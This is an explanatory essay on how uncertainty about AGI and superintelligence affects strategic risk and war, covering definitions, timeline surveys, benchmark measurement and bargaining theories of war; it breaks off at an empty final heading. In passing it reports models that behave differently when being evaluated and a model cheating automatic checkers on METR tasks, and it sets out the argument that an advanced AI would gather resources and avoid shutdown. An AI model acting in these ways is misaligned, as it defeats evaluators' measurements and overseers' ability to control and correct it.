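# Uncertainty about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as a source of strategic risk

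## What is not known about AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field. OpenAI and other companies have made AGI their explicit goal, and some strategists believe that the first country to reach it could dominate the rest. Others expect a much smaller advantage. A government deciding whether to race a rival, bargain with it, attack it or wait does not know when the technology will come, what it will do, or who is closest to it.

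### Where the threshold lies

Google DeepMind's definition of AGI is close to the one above, describing AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, defines it as a system that can efficiently pick up skills its training data did not cover. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, lists these definitions and several others in her April 2026 essay *The Term "AGI" Is Almost Useless at This Point*.

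A machine could meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a model drafts contracts, debugs code and reads X-rays better than most professionals, but needs more training before it can play an unfamiliar game. It could reasonably be called AGI under DeepMind's definition, but hardly under Chollet's. Nobody could tell from the machine alone whether it meets OpenAI's. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on which jobs people let it do. If society does not allow an AI to run large experiments on patients, the AI cannot do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is.

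Toner thinks the differences between definitions used to matter less. If AI had improved evenly, it would have met them all at about the same time. Instead, its abilities have been "jagged", superb at some tasks and poor at others that look no harder, so it may meet one definition years before another. She notes that serious people announced AGI's arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Vague definitions and shifting goalposts were also a complaint at the expert roundtable in Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025).

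Security scholars don't agree on a definition of AGI either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers that Perry World House and the RAND Corporation commissioned, has no shared definition. Sarah Kreps defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many domains. Karl Mueller adds that it must be able to improve itself. Miles Brundage avoids the term because it means so many things to different people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans, well above that of the average person.

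A state that has AGI in Mueller's sense also has the means of going beyond it, while a state that has AGI in DeepMind's sense may not. A minister who hears that a rival "has AGI" therefore learns little without knowing which definition is meant. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the AGI threshold potentially unknowable.

Superintelligence is also a vague idea, though the vagueness does less harm while superintelligence remains well beyond existing systems. Toner roughly defines it as AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

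### Five unknowns and the decisions that hang on them

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. Within the RAND volume alone, Brundage expects computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years off. The date matters most to a government deciding whether to negotiate. An agreement with inspections would probably take years to draft and longer for the parties to trust. A government that expects AGI in twenty years has time to begin work on one, but a government that expects it in two may see talks as lost time. Neither can count on the evidence to settle the question before it has to decide. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), borrows the phrase "evidence dilemma" for this problem. A government that acts early may lock in the wrong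 measures, and one that waits for proof may find that the systems have already spread.

What AGI could do for a state, in war and in its economy, is just as uncertain. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company whose model supplied the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. He thought this could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks, and that wide military use of AGI might also tip older contests, such as the one between forces that hide and sensors that find them. James Fearon, in the RAND volume, expects far less. He argues that neither new weapons nor higher productivity would let one nuclear power safely invade another. On the economic side, Narayanan and Kapoor point to electricity and computing, which took decades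 after their invention to change how people worked. Whether a state should race, and how much safety, money and goodwill it should give up to come first, depends on how much AGI would help it. If Fearon is right, coming first would give a state little power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

It is also not known how quickly ASI would follow AGI. It could follow quickly if AI systems did part of the work of AI research and the better systems that resulted did more of it, a loop whose gains may extend to the design and manufacture of chips. A rapid rise in capability of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Toner (2025) gave a modest example, Google's use of its Gemini model to speed up model training by 1 percent, and named bugs, poor research judgement and physical constraints as things that could slow the loop. A year later Rendall and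 colleagues judged that its early stages were arguably visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a loop is possible but doubt that it would keep accelerating, because data collection, computing costs and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas would all slow it. They add that either AGI or the loop might exist for a long time without the other.

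How quickly ASI follows AGI matters a great deal to a state that would rather wait. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy that China might choose, in which it lets the Americans get to AGI first, collects the results through espionage, and then puts the technology to better use. This plan is sensible and cheap if ASI comes years after AGI, but if ASI comes within weeks, the leader may be too far ahead to catch before the follower has copied anything useful.

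Governments also cannot be sure how close a rival is to AGI. Analysts can count missiles, but progress in AI, as Kreps observes, lies in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Even someone with full access would struggle to judge it, because tests measure AI ability badly and, as FAS reports, some models behave differently when they are being evaluated. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AGI has no equivalent of the explosion that left no doubt the Manhattan Project had succeeded. A government that intends to stop a rival's project by force has to act after the project becomes threatening and before it succeeds, but it cannot see clearly when either point is reached.

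Last, nobody knows whether the builders of a superintelligent system could control it. Rendall and colleagues explain that control is difficult partly because developers train AI by rewarding some of its behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. The differences between those goals may show only later, in situations that the training never covered. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this worry confuses capability with power, because people decide what an AI may access and who supervises it, and firms have commercial reasons to keep that supervision. Their reply depends on those incentives surviving a race between states, which Rendall and colleagues fear would erode them. The answer affects whether governments have anything to negotiate about. If control is likely to fail, winning the race would harm the winner too, so even bitter rivals share an interest in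 holding back, though much of that shared interest disappears if control is easy.

### Four kinds of not knowing

People use "uncertainty" for all of this, and the word covers at least four different conditions.

When the odds are known, the outcome is random but the chances are not in dispute, as with a fair die. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, places computer break-ins close to this case because they happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics.

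Lohn illustrates unknown odds with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. One of the three visible faces has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable guess at the chance of rolling one. But only one face in six is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this figure, 1/6, the Belief in a star. Two faces are known to be blank, which leaves 4/6, which he calls the Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance, and seeing the other three faces would close it.

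A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The views [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both yield a probability of 25 percent if one looks only at the ratio of the first two numbers. Two intelligence chiefs could therefore each report a 25 percent chance that a rival will have AGI within five years, one with strong evidence that it probably won't happen and the other with almost no evidence. A leader deciding whether to attack would want to know how much evidence was behind each estimate.

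Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes far more from ignorance than from randomness. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reaches a similar view, finding neither comparable past cases nor a theory from which to derive a probability of human extinction. According to *Dark Speculation* (2025), analysts of frontier AI cannot even list all the relevant events, let alone assign probabilities to them.

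Disagreement between experts differs from individual uncertainty, because each expert may feel quite sure. Lohn gives a courtroom example in which one witness, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and another, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Multiplying the figures gives 60 percent of the weight (0.8 × 0.75) to the case in which both witnesses are reliable, but that case is impossible because they name different killers. Averaging the two testimonies would hide how badly they conflict. Governments face a similar problem when they take advice on AGI. FAS attributes part of the disagreement to the comparisons that experts start from. Experts who think of AI as the next cryptocurrency, as electricity or as an alien species will interpret the same test results very differently.

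Finally, a rival may hide facts. Theorists of war call these private information, meaning what one state knows about its own strength or intentions and another does not. Because the rival knows these facts, it can reveal them or lie about them, a spy can steal them, and an inspector can confirm them. Spying and inspection cannot establish when AGI will arrive, because no one knows. In practice, states face a mix of facts that a rival is hiding and facts that no one knows. A foreign laboratory knows how its latest model scored last week and may conceal the score, but it can only guess what next year's model will do.

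### The strategic vocabulary

A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger. For example, a country might cripple a rival's data centres because it fears what the rival's AI could do in three years. Mueller counts missiles, cyberattacks, covert sabotage and assassination as possible means. A pre-emptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is imminent, for example because it sees the enemy fuelling missiles. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not.

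A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains, however briefly, by reaching AGI before its rivals. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which an AI finds and exploits vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks before the enemy can respond. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, for example by disabling their armed forces whenever it chose. A state could easily have a first-mover advantage without a decisive one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any lead in building AI would last, since hundreds of thousands of technologists work in the field, mostly for private firms, and secrets leak at that scale.

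Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea preserves this ability even if the enemy destroys every base on land. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find the submarines. Fearon thinks a reliable disarming strike would still be unachievable, because the attacker could never rehearse it under real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways of delivering nuclear weapons.

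Strategic stability exists when no state sees a gain in striking first or in racing for arms. Two countries with well-hidden submarines may come close to it. But stability depends on what leaders believe, as Mueller stresses. A rumour about one country's AI could make the other lose confidence in its submarines long before the AI had located any of them.

### The central question

It is not known whether uncertainty about AGI and superintelligence makes war more or less likely, or whether the effect depends on what is uncertain. A government that cannot tell how close its rival is to building either might strike early to be safe, or it might hold back because it cannot tell whether there is anything worth attacking yet. Some theories of war suggest that fear will outweigh restraint, including the security dilemma (one state's defences alarm another) and the commitment problem (no state can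 bind itself not to exploit power it gains later). Yet Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would give them little reason to start a war over it. They also warn that the same disbelief could lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of the technology.

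## Forecasts and surveys of when AGI will arrive

Several surveys and at least one detailed model estimate when AGI will arrive, with dates ranging from the next few years to the next century. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because the forecasts are about different kinds of AI systems.

### What the forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, runs a standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew on 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. FRI puts the same questions to members of the American public and to about 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments on predicting world events.

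The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of AGI's arrival made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on commercial sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

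All of these years are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't lowers the experts' probabilities to about 20 percent by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The probability therefore reaches 50 percent some years after 2050. This conversion is rough because it combines the median answers to two questions, which may not come from the same person.

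The question is also unusual in asking panelists to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take three years to agree should therefore answer 2038. Such questions are easy to mishandle. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers found an error in how it treated another question about panelists' later judgements.

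In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance of its arrival by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, assuming that science continues without disruption. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

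A headline year such as 2047 depends partly on the analysts' choices. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose a researcher gives a 10 percent chance within ten years, 20 percent within twenty and 35 percent within fifty. The year by which she would give a 50 percent chance lies beyond all three of her answers, so it depends on how the analyst extends the curve.

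The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a model rather than a poll. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to estimate how much effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need. The group's August 2026 report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened its timelines slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. An Automated Coder would fall well short of AGI as FRI defines it if it could not also do the work of lawyers and accountants, though it might speed up the research that leads to AGI.

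The heads of AI companies expect more from AI, and sooner, than Murphy and colleagues' panel does. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

### How the forecasts have moved

Forecast dates for AGI have mostly moved earlier. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. That is a large change for about a year, but the 2022 survey had only 738 respondents, and some of the shift may reflect who answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that who responds can affect group forecasts in general, and tracks named individuals instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, all researchers at AI Futures, moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved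 theirs earlier in 2026. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, links this reversal to rapid progress at the AI company Anthropic.

For one question, FRI surveyed the same people twice, nine months apart, so that changes in membership would not affect the comparison. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The ratings concern AI's importance, not the date of AGI, but fast progress over that period seems to have changed most forecasters' views only slightly.

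### Definitions and expectations

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from the AI Impacts survey, which included questions about both AI that can do every task and the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so full automation should be possible no later than AI that can do every task. Yet respondents put the even-odds year for full automation at 2116, 69 years later than for AI that can do every task. Perhaps "occupation" made them think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" made them think of work done on a screen.

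The other forecasts have smaller differences in definition. A footnote in FRI's summary describes AGI as exceeding top human performance on most non-physical work, whereas the main text sets the threshold at only the 90th percentile. FutureSearch compares individuals' forecasts under a shared definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than people can offer, and acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasts imperfectly.

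FRI's panel asked superforecasters, experts and the public when an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with an 80 percent success rate. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. Because all three groups forecast the same target, the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public reflects different expectations or different knowledge of the state of AI in 2026.

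Differing definitions can't easily explain the gap between the panel and the company leaders either, because anyone who expects superintelligence soon should expect AGI at least as soon. If the leaders use "superintelligence" in its normal sense, they disagree with most of the panel about the speed of progress. The leaders know more about their unreleased models, but they also have more to gain from exciting investors, and an outsider can't easily tell which explains their confidence.

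On these figures, differences in wording can easily shift AGI forecasts by more than the three years that separate FRI's experts from its superforecasters. The gap between the panel and the companies seems to reflect mostly differences in belief. No single percentage captures how much of the difference between forecasts is due to wording rather than belief.

Agreeing on a definition would still leave a lot of uncertainty. Across all their questions, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove, on average, only about half of the uncertainty.

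### Why measurement does not settle the matter

Tests of actual AI systems might narrow these ranges. The most widely used measure for this purpose comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 80 percent succeeds in about four out of five attempts at tasks that take a person two hours.

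Forecasts of this measure can be proved wrong quickly. When FRI's survey opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the increase both groups expected for the year, with more than seven months left. This is only one model on one benchmark, but it is a reason to take the early end of the panel's range seriously.

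In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model cheats when it satisfies the automatic checker without doing the task as intended. For different purposes, an evaluator could defensibly count such an attempt as a failure because the work is not done, count it as a success because the checker accepted the result, or exclude it.

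At forty hours a week, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half of work, 71 hours is nearly two weeks, and 270 hours is almost seven weeks. The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a scoring rule. If horizons doubled every four months, for example, the difference would equal about a year and a half of progress. A forecast that takes time horizons as its input, as the AI Futures model does, is subject to this uncertainty as well as its own.

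Even if everyone agreed on a model's test score, it would be harder to establish what the score implies about the model's abilities outside the test. FAS calls this the problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model that passes the entrance exam for American law schools has not shown that it can practise law. It may also solve a hard coding problem once and fail on a similar one the next time, which is a serious defect in a system meant to replace an employee. A low score may also hide dangers that appear only when someone connects the model to other software or uses it to carry out a determined plan.

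### Three views of where AI is going

FAS sorts the wider debate into three camps, and they help to explain why more test results have not brought agreement.

The "mirage" camp thinks that today's AI has basic limitations that will persist. They believe that companies and investors have mistaken selective demonstrations and gameable tests for general ability, and that talk of AGI serves to sustain funding. They point to earlier "AI winters", when funding collapsed after grand promises failed. They worry about wasted capital, fraud and officials who neglect present harms to prepare for imaginary ones.

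The "normal technology" camp, named after an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, shares their expectation of slow but important change as firms, armies and bureaucracies reorganise around AI. Its members worry that people will trust unreliable systems and that some states will adopt AI faster than others, a geopolitical concern that doesn't depend on anybody building AGI.

The "autonomous power" camp thinks that current systems may be on a path to abilities well beyond human ones, possibly within years, and that even well-meaning developers might be unable to control the result. It bases this view partly on the pace of progress, especially in software engineering, and partly on a theoretical argument that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down.

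FAS traces the split to six disagreements, including one over the choice of historical comparison. The deepest is probably over who acts. The mirage camp thinks only people and institutions do, the normal technology camp looks at people working with AI, and the autonomous power camp thinks the AI itself may become an actor. The camps also study different things, so one person discusses a model's test scores while another discusses a failed government purchase. They disagree about whether to wait for direct evidence of extreme risks, and about whether invention or adoption sets the pace. They also use "safety" to mean different things, such as preventing accidents, stopping hostile users, or controlling a system with aims of its own.

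All three camps could accept METR's numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol in full without changing their views. The mirage camp could take the model's cheating as proof that benchmark scores mean little. The normal technology camp could see an unreliable tool that needs supervision. The autonomous power camp could see an early form of what they fear in a system that gets around its examiners.

Each view also implies a different policy towards a rival. If AGI is a mirage, a rival with a crash programme to build it is wasting its money. If AI is a normal technology, rivals are competing to put it to the best use, and a few months' lead in the laboratory matters little. The rival's next model looks like a possible emergency only on the autonomous power view. FAS declines to choose between the views, though it conducts most of its own analysis through the normal technology and autonomous power views. It advises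 governments to consider, for any policy, what they would do if the policy's assumptions proved wrong.

### Surveys that touch on war

In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, polled 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). Some 58 percent expected AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task, by 2036. More than 40 percent expected another world war within the same decade.

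These two findings can't be combined, because the 58 percent of respondents who expect AGI and the 40 percent who expect a world war may overlap little or not at all. The 58 percent is also a share of respondents rather than a probability, and some of them may think AGI only slightly more likely than not. Of those who foresaw a world war, 43 percent thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, but we can't tell from the location whether AI would have helped to cause the war.

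The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. CFR's *AI Global Order Survey* defines frontier AI as whatever is at the leading edge at a given time, to avoid tying the answers to today's systems. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46 percent expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors and 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, with few taking a position in between. They suggest that the first group expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power, while the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheap. The split bears indirectly on war, because a preventive attack makes more sense against one of a few projects than against one of dozens.

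The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has a more useful design because its panelists estimated the same risk under different assumptions about AI progress. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5 percent if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 percent. Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves societies less time to adapt. However, these estimates do not separate war from other catastrophes. They also depend on AI's actual rate of progress, whereas a government may attack because of how fast it thinks a rival is advancing.

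For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States or China would build a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, and the chance that a clash between their forces at sea or in the air would cause a military casualty by then. These questions concern existing kinds of AI and ordinary military friction. None of these surveys gives the chance of war if AGI arrives, or if one state comes to believe that another is about to build it.

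### What a government can plan on

A government can still take a planning range from the forecasts. According to FRI's expert figures, there is about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039 and about the same chance of no AGI this century. A missile submarine ordered now could still be at sea in 2065, and AGI is more likely than not by then, according to the same figures. Defence plans and treaties therefore need to work whether or not AGI arrives. The company leaders' warnings and the early success of Mythos are reasons to prepare for AGI within a few years too, even if that is not the most likely case.

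Readers cannot tell from the surveys which forecaster is right, because it is too early to check the long-range predictions, and the superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions rather than on predicting when new kinds of machines would be invented.

Forecasts and surveys also cannot show what a rival's leaders believe. Researchers can question officials who agree to take part, and *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes one such survey. But leaders who are weighing a secret programme or an attack have little reason to answer candidly. US leaders might accept the median expert's date of 2050 while Chinese leaders privately expected AGI within three years. The Chinese leaders would then judge how much time they had by their own estimate.

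## Theories of war: when uncertainty leads to attack and when to restraint

If American leaders expect AGI in 2050 and Chinese leaders expect it within three years, the two governments will disagree about how urgent the matter is, but they still have good reason not to fight over it. War costs both sides lives and money, so if they could foresee roughly how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that rational leaders fail to reach such agreements mainly because states hide what they know or cannot bind themselves to keep their promises.

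### Why rivals do not simply make a deal

Suppose two states must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 is therefore better for both than war.

Fearon generalises this by setting the total value of what is in dispute at 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A the amount *a* and B the amount *b*. A does better to accept any share above *p* − *a* than to fight, and B does better to concede any share below *p* + *b*. The space between these limits is the bargaining range, which exists whenever war is costly, the issue can be divided, and neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake.

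In this model, uncertainty about who would win does not cause war when both states share it. If both put A's chances at 50 percent, they can bargain on that basis. The same should hold for AGI. Two governments that both saw an even chance of AGI by 2050 could, in principle, agree now on what each would do if it came.

Uncertainty may even widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Fearon notes that a technology which makes total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, can make war less attractive to both sides, because states care a great deal about survival. AI weapons never used in battle might have this effect, since neither government could rule out a catastrophic defeat.

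### How far along is the rival?

The bargaining range disappears if both states are sure they would win. Each would then value war at $80, and $100 cannot be divided so that both get that much. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders could disagree like this only if each knew something the other did not. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each side also wants good terms, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or to hide it for a surprise attack.

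His example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence, and they knew how much their army had improved over the previous decade. They might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of their strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe claims alone, and a detailed explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

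A state with very capable AI could be in the same position, because proving that its AI could break into a rival's military networks would mean revealing some of the flaws it had found, which the rival would then repair. Delaney observes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but cannot easily show which algorithms run inside it. The problem will get worse if companies keep their most advanced models to themselves for longer, although a few well-placed spies could greatly reduce it. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks might leave a state unaware that an enemy had already compromised its forces. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win.

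States also hide how much they will tolerate. In another of Fearon's models, one state seizes part of what is in dispute and the other decides whether to fight. Seizing more brings a larger gain if the other state gives way, but it is also more likely to start a war. A state unsure how much its rival will tolerate will usually take some risk of war, even if the two agree about who is stronger. A government pushing ahead with AGI would face the same tradeoff if it did not know how far it could go before its rival attacked.

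Asking the rival would not help much. If a state risks nothing by making a threat, it will make whichever threat gets it the best treatment, so its rival learns nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had already told each other to expect some bluster. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but largely because it makes war more likely, which a state that did not mean to fight would hesitate to do.

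### What will the rival do once it is stronger?

Even if states shared all their information, they would still face the commitment problem. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a rising state would like to promise not to exploit its later strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

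Fearon shows when this happens. The rising state can offer its rival everything in dispute today, but it cannot bind itself to be generous tomorrow. Let *p*₁ be its chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its higher chance from the next period on. Let *d* be the weight that both states give to each period relative to the one before, and let *b* again be the declining state's cost of war. The declining state attacks if

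*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b* × (1 − *d*)².

A modest difference in how far power shifts can decide whether there is war. For example, if *d* = 0.9 and control of everything in dispute is worth 1 in each period, it is worth 10 over all periods. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 55 percent, its rival never attacks, because 0.9 × 0.55 is less than 0.5. If it goes from 50 to 60 percent, the rival attacks unless war would cost it at least 4, or 40 percent of the total value at stake.

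The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than invasion. Fearon compares this to the 1991 war over Kuwait, which the United States fought to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over oil supplies, not because it expected Iraq to invade America. Similarly, a country that fell behind in AGI might expect its rival to dictate terms on trade or territory without sending troops.

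Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, including wars over things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights. A dispute over AI chips could work the same way, because a state that conceded chips now would face a stronger rival in the next negotiation. AI could also shift power suddenly. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects steady increases in data and computing power to produce sudden jumps in ability. He is writing about war between people and AI systems, but a jump in one country's AI would disrupt a bargain between two states for the same reason.

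The problem is most serious with superintelligence. States usually have some reason to keep a treaty, since other countries can punish them for breaking it. Delaney points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would no longer have to fear punishment, and thinks a country that developed ASI alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. One reader of the essay put the chance below 10 percent, mainly because a nuclear second strike is so hard to prevent. Another expected foreign governments to see ASI as a benign commercial product. Leaders who held either reader's view would have much less reason to attack.

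A large advantage from striking first would make bargains still harder to keep. Fearon likens this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful split is safe if striking first rather than second raises one side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of everything in dispute. If striking first raises that chance from 20 to 80 percent, those costs must total at least 60 percent to keep the peace. A surprise cyberattack by AGI might create such an advantage. Even so, Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

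Better information does not always prevent war when commitment is the problem. Powell recounts that Britain made growing concessions in the 1930s while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, and went to war after it became confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. An inspection that showed a rival to be months from superintelligence could likewise end a government's doubts and start a war. Delaney concedes that transparency about AI could backfire in this way.

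### Is the programme civilian or military?

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma, in which one state's defences alarm another, is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Outsiders would find AGI very hard to classify, because the same model could design medicines and look for flaws in an enemy's software, and its owners could switch it between these jobs without building anything that a satellite would see.

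Fearon accepts that the security dilemma can lead to arms races but denies that it explains war by itself. If a nervous state expects its rival to attack in response to its arming, it has every reason to seek a bargain first. If it does not expect the attack, it has miscalculated, and one still has to explain why the rival failed to warn it convincingly. On this view, doubts about whether an AI programme is civilian could easily start a race to AGI, the kind of race that the mathematical models study, but war would need a further cause.

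The commitment problem could give a state a reason to attack even if it knew what a rival's AGI was currently doing. An inspector might truthfully report that the AGI was doing only civilian work, but the rival's government could still take control of it the following year.

### Arming in secret

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, which other states can try to deter, rather than from economic growth. In the paper's model, peace holds if everyone can see the decision, because a state considering a new weapon knows that its rival would attack if it started. If the state can hide the work, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

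No blanket policy solves this problem for the watching state. If it always waited for proof, its rival could safely arm in secret, but if it attacked on every suspicion, its rival would gain nothing by staying unarmed. Some risk of attacking an innocent state therefore remains as long as programmes can be hidden.

AGI does not fit this model neatly. A government could easily hide a decision to use its models for war, even though the huge data centre running them is hard to conceal. The threat of attack may also be less effective at deterring a country from building AGI than from building nuclear weapons, because giving up advanced AI may mean losing a major source of growth, while giving up a nuclear weapons programme leaves most of the economy intact. Since the same investment could produce both growth and military power, a government could build an AGI for sound economic reasons and still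 appear to its rival to be arming.

### Programmes that finish at an unknown date

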